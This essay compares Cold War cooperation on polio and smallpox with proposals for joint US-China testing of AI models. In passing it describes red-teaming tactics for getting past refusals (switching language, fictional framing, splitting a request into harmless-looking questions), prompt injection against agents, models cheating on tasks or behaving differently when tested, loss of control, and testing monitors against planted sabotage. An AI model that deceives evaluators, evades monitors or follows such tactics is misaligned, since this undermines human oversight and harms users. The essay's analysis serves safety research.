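# Lessons from Cold War biomedical cooperation for joint AI safety testing

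## The Cold War health programmes and the testing of AI models

Between 1956 and 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against polio and smallpox while preparing for war with each other. The American virologist Albert Sabin sent his experimental polio vaccine to colleagues in Leningrad and Moscow, who gave it to millions of Soviet children. Both governments also supplied vaccine for the smallpox campaign of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, and by the end of the 1970s the smallpox virus survived only in laboratories.

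Governments and companies now test advanced AI models for danger. The Cold War health programmes are relevant to whether the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI and also rivals, could plan, run or check some of those tests together. The programmes are among the few large cases of rivals jointly testing something new and risky, though the two sides also compete over AI models, unlike polio vaccines.

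### Polio and smallpox

Polio is a viral infection that mostly affects young children. The virus enters through the mouth, usually from traces of an infected person's faeces, multiplies in the gut and sometimes invades the nervous system, where it causes paralysis that is usually permanent. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, up to 90% of infected people have mild symptoms or none, and 5-10% of those paralysed die when their breathing muscles stop working. There is no cure.

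By the 1950s both superpowers had a polio problem. Franklin's *A Cold War vaccine* reports 57,628 American cases in 1952, more than 21,000 of them paralytic. The Soviet rate was the lowest in Europe in 1929, at 0.54 cases per 100,000 people, but had risen to 9.4 by 1957.

Smallpox was older and far deadlier than polio. It caused fever, then a rash of pus-filled bumps, and killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. It was also much easier to fight. Edward Jenner had made a vaccine from the related cowpox virus in 1796, and a single dose gave long protection. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's own history of the campaign, lists the other advantages: villagers could recognise the rash as readily as doctors could, only people with the rash passed the disease on, and successive rounds of cases were 10-14 days apart.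 An outsider could therefore check a claim that a district was free of smallpox largely by going there and looking, whereas most polio infections had no visible signs.

### Killed and live vaccines

A vaccine exposes the body to something similar enough to a dangerous virus that the body can then fight the real one. There were two ways to do this for polio.

Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, made an injected polio vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Dead virus cannot infect anyone, but too much treatment makes the vaccine ineffective, and too little leaves some virus alive. *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) reports that a faulty batch from the Cutter laboratories gave almost 200 Americans paralytic polio in the spring of 1955.

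Sabin used live virus, which he weakened by growing it through many generations in monkey kidney tissue until it no longer caused paralysis. Children swallow the vaccine, so it needs no needle. The virus multiplies in the gut for several weeks and spreads to other people, who may become immune without seeing a doctor. This makes the vaccine cheap and fast to use on a whole population.

The drawback of a live vaccine is that the virus can change as it multiplies. In *Oral Polio Vaccine (OPV)*, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative now puts the risk of paralysis from the vaccine at about 1 in 2.7 million doses, and warns that the weakened virus can regain its power to paralyse if it circulates for long among unvaccinated children. In 1956 people had no such figure, only results like those of Hilary Koprowski, a competitor of Sabin's, who tried his own live vaccine in Belfast that year. Vargha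 recounts that the strain turned virulent again in the volunteers' bodies.

### Why a vaccine needs a field trial

Laboratory work can show that a vaccine produces antibodies, but only a field trial, which tests the vaccine on people in everyday life, can show whether it protects children from paralysis during an ordinary polio summer. For polio, that trial had to be enormous.

In *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, Meier works through the arithmetic for the 1954 American trial of Salk's vaccine. The example assumes that the vaccine prevents half of all cases and that polio strikes 50 in every 100,000 children in a season.

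- With 40,000 vaccinated children and 40,000 others, researchers should expect about 10 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. A useless vaccine would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.
- With 100,000 in each group, they should expect 25 cases against 50. Chance would produce that gap less than one time in a hundred.

Only about half of the cases were paralytic, and some districts would have few cases that year, so the organisers included well over a million children.

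Besides being large, the trial needed a comparison group in the same places at the same time, because polio cases could fall sharply without a vaccine. American cases fell by more than two thirds between 1931 and 1932, and a vaccine introduced in 1931 would have seemed to cause the drop. In about half of the areas, the trial randomly assigned children to receive vaccine or salt water, and neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knew which a child had received. In those areas, 16 per 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, compared with 57 per 100,000 of those who received salt water.

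Once millions of American children had received Salk's killed polio vaccine, too few unvaccinated children remained in the country for a fair test of Sabin's vaccine, so he had to look for trial participants abroad.

### A short chronology

- February 1949: the Soviet Union and two associated republics resign from WHO. Their telegrams, as N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency* summarised them, complained that WHO was doing too little to control disease and to spread medical advances.
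- July 1955: a Soviet delegate announces that his country will resume its activity, according to N.Z. Press Association's *World Health Organisation*.
- January to June 1956: the virologists Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoli Smorodintsev tour American laboratories, and Sabin makes a return visit to the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *Revealed* dates his partnership with Chumakov from these meetings.
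- May 1957: delegations from the Soviet Union, Albania, Bulgaria and Poland return to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, after an absence of eight years by the count of the United Nations' *The World Health Organization (WHO)*. In July WHO's polio experts recommend larger and carefully designed trials of live vaccines.
- 1958: Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposes to the Assembly, then meeting in Minneapolis, that WHO eradicate smallpox. The Assembly adopts the goal in May 1959.
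- 1959-60: the Soviet polio trials reach their peak and turn into mass vaccination. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961) gives 15.2 million people vaccinated in the first year and about 77.5 million in the second.
- 1967: WHO begins an intensified smallpox campaign.
- 1977: Somalia has the last natural case.
- December 1979: an independent commission certifies that smallpox is gone. Soviet and American members sit in the same front row in a photograph of the commission at Google Arts & Culture. WHO makes the formal declaration in May 1980.

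Other accounts give different dates for some of these events. Origins, a history magazine, dates Zhdanov's proposal to 1959, the year of the vote, and some histories say the Soviet absence began in 1948.

*Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) traces the quarrel behind the walkout largely to medical technology that the United States would not share. The US government had refused export licences for machines that WHO needed to help eastern European countries make penicillin, and by August 1950 eight countries had announced that they were leaving WHO. American export controls on advanced AI chips have given China a similar grievance.

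From 1959 to 1967, the smallpox programme existed but achieved much less than its founders had promised. The 1959 vote was unanimous but committed governments to very little. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* gives an estimated vaccination cost of $97.7 million and a WHO smallpox budget of about $190,000 for 1960. When the intensified campaign began, 31 countries or territories still had the disease. According to *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, they and others reported 131,776 cases in 1967, but field staff came to think that only about one case in a hundred was reported. That would mean some 13 million cases. Both powers were at least donating vaccine by then. The same chapter credits the Soviet Union with more than 75 million doses that year, mainly for Asia, and the United States with about 25 million for Africa.

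### How people test an AI model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, with stated rules for scoring. Suppose testers worry that a company's model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. They write 200 questions about practical laboratory problems that specialists learn to solve at the bench and that textbooks leave out. They put every question to the model in the same way, mark the answers against a key, and give the same questions to working virologists. If the virologists average 40% and the model scores 70%, the company has a reason to add safeguards before releasing the model, or to withhold it.

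A model's test score depends on the test conditions as much as on the questions. A model may score much higher if it can use a search engine or has ten attempts at each question instead of one. If two laboratories leave these conditions unspecified, they can get different results from the same model without either making a mistake.

Other evaluations measure a model's tendencies. Testers might give a model a programming task that it can finish only by cheating, run the task 500 times, and count how often it cheats and how often it reports that the task can't be done.

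Red-teaming has no set of correct answers to score a model against. Testers try to make the model do harm or break its rules, so that they find its weaknesses before someone else does. For example, a tester asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the tester asks again in another language, then as a scene for a novel, then as twenty harmless-looking questions in separate conversations. If one of these works, the tester records the method and the company tries to block it. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers found none in the time they had.

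Meier's problem of rare events also applies to AI testing. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, a tester who makes 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 30,000 requests. AI testers can run tests this large much more easily than Salk and Sabin could, because requests are cheap and nobody falls ill. But they also face a difficulty that Salk and Sabin did not. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

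The companies that build the models do much of this testing themselves. They have the fullest access, including to versions without safeguards, but they are assessing their own products. That is one reason why several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In the same year China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of existing institutions. Outside testers include university groups, contractors and non-profit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. What they can find depends heavily on how much access a company gives them.

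### Why rivals might want the same answer

Zhdanov's case for eradicating smallpox rested partly on self-interest. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease at home in 1936, yet it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing it in from Afghanistan and Iran. Countries without smallpox had to keep paying for vaccination as long as other countries had it.

Dangerous AI models could put states in a similar position. People in one country can use another country's model over the internet. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the right computers can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Even the best American test does not protect Americans from a Chinese model that nobody tested for the same danger, and the reverse is true for China.

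When an American agency calls a Chinese model unsafe, people in Beijing can easily take the finding for trade policy, and people in Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese finding about an American model. A joint test, which both sides plan, run or check together, might produce a result that neither could dismiss. Holding back a profitable model is also easier if the rival accepts the evidence and holds back as well.

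A serious objection to this is that a rival can learn what to look for from good questions about growing viruses, and can use a successful red-team method as an attack until somebody fixes the flaw. A government might also prefer to keep secret what it knows about weaknesses in the other side's models. The seriousness of these risks probably depends on what is being tested, so the rivals must first choose a subject that both can examine together at acceptable risk.

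After that, officials on each side need permission at home and political cover against the charge of helping an enemy. The US-China dialogue on AI of 2026 belongs to this stage. The partners then have to exchange material. In the 1950s that meant virus strains and vaccine, and for AI it would mean access to models or the tests themselves. They have to run the test the same way in more than one country and check results that the other side has strong reason to make look better than they are. They also have to agree on common standards, perhaps with a neutral host, as WHO was for smallpox. Finally, they have to plan for the possibility that a partner cooperates in public while concealing a weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did. A plan for a first joint test between the United States and China would need to address each of these stages.

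## Choosing a subject that both rivals can afford to test together

Polio and smallpox were good subjects for two rivals to work on together because both countries wanted to be rid of them and neither had much to lose by sharing what it knew. Polio paralysed children in both countries, and both governments kept paying for smallpox vaccination in case travellers brought the disease back. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of vaccination in the United States at $15-20 million a year, for a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. The United States eventually spent $32 million on the worldwide campaign, roughly the cost of two years of vaccination at home.

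Officials could also see whether the work was succeeding, because they could count paralysed children and smallpox rashes.

The shared knowledge had little military value. An army can use a polio vaccine for little besides preventing polio. Smallpox is less clear, because a country that can produce freeze-dried vaccine in bulk has some of the skills for producing the smallpox virus in bulk, and the Soviet Union had a smallpox weapons programme. But the Soviet Union was already making freeze-dried vaccine when it proposed the campaign, and offered 25 million doses a year, so American help with vaccination probably taught it little it could use in a weapon.

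### What makes a disease eradicable

Public health experts have since written down what sets a disease like smallpox apart. They define eradication as a permanent, deliberate reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, after which nobody needs to keep up preventive measures. Elimination means reaching zero in one region, where those measures usually have to continue. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, gives three main signs that a disease is eradicable, as a workshop agreed on them in 1997:

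- An effective intervention, such as a vaccine, can stop the infection from spreading.
- Practical diagnostic tools can find the infections that might spread further, and laboratories with few resources can use them.
- The virus or parasite cannot survive without humans. It has no other vertebrate host and does not multiply in the environment.

Smallpox easily meets all three. Polio is harder to diagnose, since most infected people have no visible signs. A campaign to eradicate it began in 1988, with a target date of 2000. According to CSIS, the campaign has cut cases by 99.9%, but it has cost more than $18 billion and is still not finished.

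The workshop also set political conditions. The disease must matter to people in many countries, leaders must commit at the highest level, and the strategy must already have worked in a limited area. *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* describes a similar list from a group that met at the Carter Center, an American foundation, from 1988. That group also asked whether a disease needed to be eradicated or whether controlling it would be enough. By 1993 it had considered more than 80 diseases and judged six eradicable.

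These lists came after the smallpox campaign and partly describe why it worked, so smallpox predictably scores well on them. Malaria is a more useful test of the lists.

### The failed malaria campaign

The World Health Assembly approved a global malaria eradication programme in 1955, when the Soviet Union was still outside WHO. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person, so the plan was to spray the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more. In early trials this stopped transmission, and malaria did not always return when the spraying ended.

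The programme had strong American support, partly for Cold War reasons. One of its advocates, the malariologist Paul Russell, warned that malaria could leave a community open to "political germs". Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe what went wrong:

- Mosquitoes in Greece were already resistant to DDT in 1951. Supporters of the programme treated this as a reason to hurry, before the insecticide stopped working elsewhere.
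- WHO's experts assumed that they knew enough and that further research was unnecessary. They wrote one plan for every country, although nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa.
- Campaign managers asked for exact figures for when to stop spraying. The experts supplied some, such as fewer than 0.5 infections per 1,000 people a year, and told managers to use local judgement as well. Managers soon treated the figures as fixed rules.
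- Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had been a model for training malaria specialists. Its surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and a large epidemic followed in 1968-69.
- The United States had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, and stopped paying in 1963.

In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could only try to control malaria for the time being, rather than eradicate it. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* points to further biological obstacles. Some mosquitoes bit people outdoors and never touched the walls sprayed with insecticide. Some people carried the parasite without symptoms, and two species of the parasite could lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months or years later.

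Malaria failed the technical criteria but did fairly well on the political ones, at least until the funding ended. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen 2019) contrasts smallpox's long-lasting vaccine with malaria tools that health workers must hand out repeatedly. It also credits the backing of both superpowers with helping the smallpox programme survive inside a sceptical WHO.

The choice of disease explains only part of the difference. Smallpox programmes made some of the same mistakes, such as measuring progress by the number of vaccinations instead of cases. WHO first recommended that every country vaccinate at least 80% of its people, and later told countries to look for outbreaks and vaccinate around them. The smallpox staff changed their methods when the evidence changed, whereas the malaria programme did so much too late.

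The medical criteria for eradication apply only loosely to AI, because a joint test has the more modest aim of producing a result that both sides accept. Its subject must still be a problem that both countries have, with failures that testers can detect and some way to fix them. The subject must also be safe to share with a rival, which mattered less for diseases.

### Which parts of AI safety rivals could share

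Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take up this question of safe sharing. They list four risks:

- Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It could help one rival more than the other. The country in the lead has most reason to fear this.
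- It could expose other national secrets. To estimate what AI-run cyberattacks would do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of technical work.

| Area | What it covers | Main risks | Verdict |
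|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Inspectors could learn about a rival's hardware and security; a hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Governments could steer the standards towards their own interests | Easier |
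| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner could tamper with the system or use its computing power for something harmful | Harder |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing what models can do and how safe they are | Test techniques could improve a rival's models; some subjects involve secrets; joint testing may require access to models | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues based these verdicts on their judgement of examples and did not measure how much information past cooperation had leaked. They add that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas.

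Evaluations are the most important area for a joint test. Much of the concern there is about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers need elicitation because a model may do badly only because its instructions were poor. But a technique that raises a test score can also improve a product. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it.

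These problems affect some evaluations more than others. According to Bucknall and colleagues, testers can study models' false and biased answers, for example, without revealing national secrets. They also see particular value in testing models in many languages, since no single country has all the linguistic and cultural knowledge required. The risk also depends on how the partners work together, since writing a set of questions jointly is less risky than letting a rival's staff into the systems that run the test.

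### Proposals to begin with extreme risks

Two proposals from 2026 start with more dangerous subjects. One is by Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and is also one of Bucknall's co-authors. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two governments should first discuss how to test models for extreme risks, because criminals or terrorists can misuse a model anywhere, whichever country built it, and neither government can prevent that alone. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, for example, but they should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

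In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander suggest three subjects: cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They want technical experts to exchange testing methods regularly without bargaining, so that neither side makes its safety work conditional on concessions from the other. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

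Both proposals are mainly about exchanging methods, so they conflict less than they seem to with Bucknall and colleagues' advice to choose less sensitive subjects for evaluations. Exchanging methods is closer to writing protocols than to running a test together, and Bucknall and colleagues rate writing protocols as the easier of the two. The two governments have planned roughly this kind of exchange. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they plan to use their new dialogue to share testing methods and set up a channel for alerts about serious incidents.

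Rivals that exchange methods may each get better at testing their own models, but neither learns whether the other's models are dangerous. To find that out, they need a common test, or at least results they can compare.

### How an AI model differs from a virus

Unlike the poliovirus, an AI model is a commercial product and may also be a military asset. A bad test result can cost the developer sales, and a tester with enough access may learn how to copy the model's abilities. Companies and governments guard such assets closely, as the example of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, shows. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Mythos found previously unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic set up a project to help other organisations protect their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive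 refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

The comparison with a virus is a little unfair, though, because the 1950s trials tested a vaccine, and vaccines had inventors, manufacturers and national prestige behind them. Rivals have also shared safety devices for assets they guarded at least as closely. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States could share basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

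Similarly, the partners in an AI test could share the test without sharing their models. Each could run it on its own models, or both could run it on models whose weights anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander describe almost all Chinese models as open in this way. But governments would learn little from testing public models about the strongest private ones, which probably worry them most.

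Another difference is that sharing a test can make it less useful, which isn't true of a vaccine. Sabin lost nothing by sharing his vaccine with the Soviet Union, and each child it immunized made the virus a little less likely to reach others. If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model's later scores will be too high. People can also learn how to do dangerous work, such as growing viruses, by reading questions about it.

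The usual answer is to separate the method from the content, as Singer proposes for red teams. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure test environments that keep the test data private. But secrecy about elicitation makes the results harder to compare. Suppose a model scores 60% when American testers run the test and 35% when Chinese testers do. They can't tell whether one team made a mistake or the other had better prompts unless they discuss the techniques that both are withholding. For less sensitive subjects, they could share everything, and the difficulty of comparing results would mostly disappear.

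Measurement is the hardest difference to deal with. Doctors in Leningrad and Ohio could agree on whether a child was paralysed, while AI testers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Singer describes the AI tests in both countries as new and largely unstandardised. Models also change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. In these respects AI is more like malaria than smallpox, because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and many carriers had no symptoms to count.

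The polio researchers counted one outcome, paralysis, in two groups of children, rather than measuring the danger of polio in general. AI testers can choose an equally narrow outcome, such as whether a model sent a confidential file to the wrong person. There is also slight evidence that testers in the two countries can agree on harder subjects. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. This is one person's remark, and a real comparison would need both teams to test the same models.

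The malaria campaign also shows how people can misuse a narrow measure. Its managers applied their threshold for stopping spraying even where local conditions called for caution. A company whose model passes an agreed test could likewise treat the pass as proof that the model is safe.

### Four possible subjects

A good first subject would be a problem that both countries already have, and one where testers on both sides would count failures the same way. The test should reveal little that a rival could use to mount an attack or improve its own models. Developers should also be able to fix much of what the testers find, because both sides have a reason to hide bad results if they can't fix the problems.

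Resistance to misuse in several languages is a good subject for joint testing by most of these criteria. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, particularly one in which its developer has done little safety training. Both sides can contribute, since Chinese and American testers each know their own country's slang and common frauds much better than the other side does. Testers can count how often a model complies, and developers can respond with more training in the languages where it complies too often.

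The two countries would find it difficult to agree on what counts as harmful. Beijing wants models to refuse political content that Americans would consider free speech, so the testers would have to limit the tests to acts that both countries treat as crimes. Fraud would be a better choice than weapons, because prompts about fraud would contain little dangerous knowledge. The testers should tell the developer about any successful prompt before they tell the partner, so that the developer has time to block it.

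The best subject to test first is probably whether AI agents leak private data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. Testers could fill an imaginary company's mailbox with invented salaries and medical records, ask the agent to arrange a meeting, and check whether its messages reveal any of these details. The test needs no real private data, failures are easy to count, and businesses in both countries want agents that protect confidential information.

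Another version of this test has someone hide instructions in a web page or an email to trick the AI agent into handing over data. An intelligence service could use a successful attack against the other country's AI agents, and might prefer that nobody fix the weakness. A first test could leave out such attacks and cover only accidental leaks, which would make it less valuable but much easier for both governments to accept.

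Cyberattack ability is the most urgent of the four subjects and perhaps the hardest to test together. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see cybersecurity as a shared weakness the two countries could work on together, despite American accusations of AI theft. Results are also fairly easy to measure, since a model either breaks into a practice computer or fails to. But a realistic test may reveal flaws in real software, and strong elicitation would show a rival how to get more from its own attack tools. The two sides would do better to test their own models separately and discuss general procedures, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. If that went well, they could move to a common set of harmless practice tasks.

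Loss of human control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is the subject most like a disease. A government may want a model good at cyberattacks, but it has little use for one it cannot control. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to learn how to prevent loss of control, and less reason than usual to hide what they already know about preventing it.

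There is little agreement on what to measure. At the meeting described in CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than 30 Chinese and American participants were still working on a common understanding of "loss of control". A year later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule covers how armed forces use AI, so it gives testers nothing to measure in a model. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, since a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

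A more practical start would be to test the systems that monitor AI models. Bucknall and colleagues think this avoids some of the risks of testing the models directly. For example, testers could write several hundred records of an agent's work, plant sabotage in some of them, and count how many cases each monitoring system catches. Neither side would have to show the other its models. A list of what a monitor misses would still help anyone trying to evade it, so the partners should build monitors for the test rather than use the ones that guard real systems.

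## Winning permission at home

Even if the subject of a joint test is safe, someone in each government has to approve the work and defend it afterwards. Officials need political cover, meaning reasons and permissions that let them cooperate with a rival without being punished for it at home. Polio researchers could begin with very little cover because at first they only wanted to travel and exchange samples. The smallpox campaign needed vaccine and money from both governments for years, so leaders had to justify it in public.

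### Clearance for the polio work

American scientists in the 1950s could not count on their government to let them go abroad. It rejected 600 passport applications on political grounds in the years up to 1958, according to Vargha. But the FBI and the State Department both approved Sabin's exchanges with Soviet virologists, and these went ahead even though the Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help in making biological weapons. The warning had some basis, since skill in growing one virus carries over to others.

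Rising polio at home gave Soviet officials a more pressing reason to agree. The historian Saul Benison, whom Vargha cites, argues that the growing number of cases convinced them that ignoring American research was harmful. Borrowing from Americans had also become safer. Under Stalin, official doctrine treated Soviet science as separate and superior, but this changed gradually after his death. Sabin recalled that the vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences defended him at a lecture by saying there was only one kind of genetics, "the kind that gives reproducible results".

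The two governments had no general arrangement for such contacts until January 1958, when they signed the Lacy-Zarubin agreement on exchanges in science, medicine, education and culture. By then Sabin and Chumakov had visited each other's countries, and Smorodintsev had begun small trials with Sabin's strain in Leningrad. The agreement therefore can't explain how the polio work began, but it probably made later visits easier to approve, since an official could present each one as part of a reciprocal programme instead of a favour to the other side.

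Both governments could also defend cooperation on polio as a way to save children from disability and death. Vargha argues that this aim let officials on both sides act against their general policy. People in the West did not think of polio as a communist disease, and people in the East did not blame it on imperialism. Basil O'Connor, president of the American National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, told scientists from both blocs at a 1960 conference in Copenhagen that "there is no cold war" in their work.

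### Suspicion and credit

Some Soviet virologists firmly opposed Sabin's vaccine. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician, met a group of them in Moscow, where he had gone with a delegation that was to help the Hungarian government choose between Salk's vaccine and Sabin's. They argued that Salk's was safe because Americans had tested it on their own people, but that Sabin's might be dangerous because Americans did not want to test it at home. As Boda remembered it, some even suspected an American scheme to destroy millions of Soviet children.

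It was reasonable to ask why a rival was offering a vaccine that it did not use itself, although the innocent explanation was that too few American children were still unvaccinated. Chinese officials would ask the same about an American safety test that no American company had run on its own models. The simplest answer would be to run the test at home first and show them the results.

Boda's delegation recommended Sabin's vaccine and kept quiet about the Soviet objections to it. Boda wrote that Hungary could not have used the vaccine if people had known of them. The vaccine worked well in Hungary, so the silence did no obvious harm. Still, officials who have staked their reputations on a joint project have a reason to hide doubts about its safety, and the partners in an AI test would have the same temptation.

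Once the vaccine had succeeded, politicians and officials in both blocs claimed it. Vargha gives several examples:

- A Hungarian newsreel announced that a new polio vaccine had arrived "from the Soviet Union".
- Czechoslovakia's chief hygienist called the mass vaccination proof of his health ministry's organising ability.
- In 1966 the director of Budapest's epidemiology station told a Communist Party meeting that capitalist countries could not come close to the socialist results, because of their economic problems.
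- Some Hungarians who grew up under communism still believe that Sabin was Russian.

American officials had the opposite problem. They had to explain why an American vaccine had its first mass trials abroad. At a congressional hearing in 1961, Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist of the US health department, stressed that researchers had "started and worked on" all the questions in the United States before going overseas.

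The United States was also slow to adopt Sabin's vaccine. Regulators had licensed Salk's vaccine in two hours in 1955 but took more than three years over Sabin's. Memories of the Cutter accident and the wide use of Salk's vaccine explain part of the delay. Health officials also associated free mass vaccination with "socialised medicine", a politically damaging label during the Cold War.

This rivalry over credit was a nuisance, but it also made cooperation easier to defend. An American had developed the strains, and Soviet doctors had given them to millions of people, so each government could tell its public only about its own country's contribution and still be truthful.

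Credit for a joint AI test may be harder to share. If the test compares Chinese and American models, a good result for one country's companies will probably embarrass the other's. The partners could avoid some of this embarrassment by agreeing not to publish a ranking, or by testing something other than the companies' products, such as monitoring systems built for the purpose.

### Competing campaigns against disease

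Prestige mattered from the start in the smallpox campaign. Lenin had ordered the vaccination of the whole population in 1919, and Soviet leaders celebrated the end of smallpox at home as a success for their system. By 1958 Khrushchev wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) shows that a worldwide campaign based on Soviet methods and vaccine served both Soviet prestige and coexistence. Zhdanov also flattered his American hosts in Minneapolis by opening with an 1806 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

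The American delegates showed little enthusiasm for the Soviet smallpox proposal. Their government was the main backer of the malaria campaign, in which the Soviet Union had no role. Soviet officials saw that campaign as an attempt to gain influence in poorer countries, and Manela thinks they had good reason to. They made the smallpox proposal as a bid to take the lead. When the World Health Assembly discussed it again in 1959, the American delegation stayed silent. Officials in Washington thought that if the Soviet Union wanted to show its commitment to world health, it could support the malaria programme. For the next several years, the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

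By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was clearly falling short, and many American health experts now preferred smallpox as the target for eradication. One of them had written in 1962 that eradicating smallpox was "almost certainly" possible, but eradicating malaria only "perhaps" so. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation in developing countries, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration was looking for ways to repair it.

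Officials who favoured the smallpox campaign then used events scheduled for 1965 to seek White House support. WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme for World Health Day in April, and someone at the US health department suggested that Johnson issue a statement for the occasion, which the White House agreed to do. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and a committee Johnson had appointed was planning the American contribution. On 18 May, during that year's World Health Assembly, the White House announced that the United States was ready to help make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

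The announcement promised no money, but other people could cite it. American diplomats in countries with smallpox proposed programmes to carry it out. Paul Lambin, the health minister of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), raised it with US aid officials in Washington. Later that year Johnson's staff put smallpox eradication on a list of new health programmes for him to approve.

Johnson had described International Cooperation Year as a chance to get past the politics of the Cold War, but his officials often made a different case to Americans. One said he would leave aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and speak only of self-interest. He argued that disease and poverty bred communism, so the United States had to improve poor people's health if it wanted to lead the free world. Manela points out that, by this reasoning, the Soviet Union would be helping to defeat itself.

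### How rivalry helped

Manela argues that the Cold War helped produce this cooperation. The superpowers were competing for influence in the developing world, so each took an interest in problems there that it might otherwise have ignored. Manela calls the result arguably their most successful collaboration of the Cold War.

The programme was also politically convenient. Its international costs were about $98 million, very little compared with American military spending. Neither government could easily use it to pressure other countries, as Johnson tried to with food aid to India. WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have given the other.

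After the first decisions, leaders on both sides paid the programme little attention, which left middle-ranking officials free to run it. For example, David Sencer, the head of what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sent staff and money to fight smallpox in Bangladesh. He reasoned that his duty to protect Americans required it, and few people questioned him.

Politics still mattered at this level. Soviet officials thought a Russian should lead the programme, since it had been their idea, and were unhappy when the job went to an American, Donald Henderson. The next May, Dmitry Venediktov, who led the Soviet delegation, told Henderson that they had checked him out and now believed he was honest and a good scientist. Henderson always credited the Soviet Union with proposing the campaign, and when problems arose he discussed them with its officials in private.

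Years later, when the staff wrote their final report, the Soviet co-author refused to include a quotation from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a famous dissident. Henderson remembered this as the collaboration's only real failure. Manela, who studied the archives, finds that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson described.

Rivalry explains the American decision of 1965 better than the years before. From 1958 each superpower favoured the campaign it had sponsored, which delayed the smallpox programme by about seven years. Smallpox was still killing an estimated two million people a year in 1967. Rivalry also explains less about polio, since Soviet officials wanted the vaccine mainly because Soviet children were falling ill.

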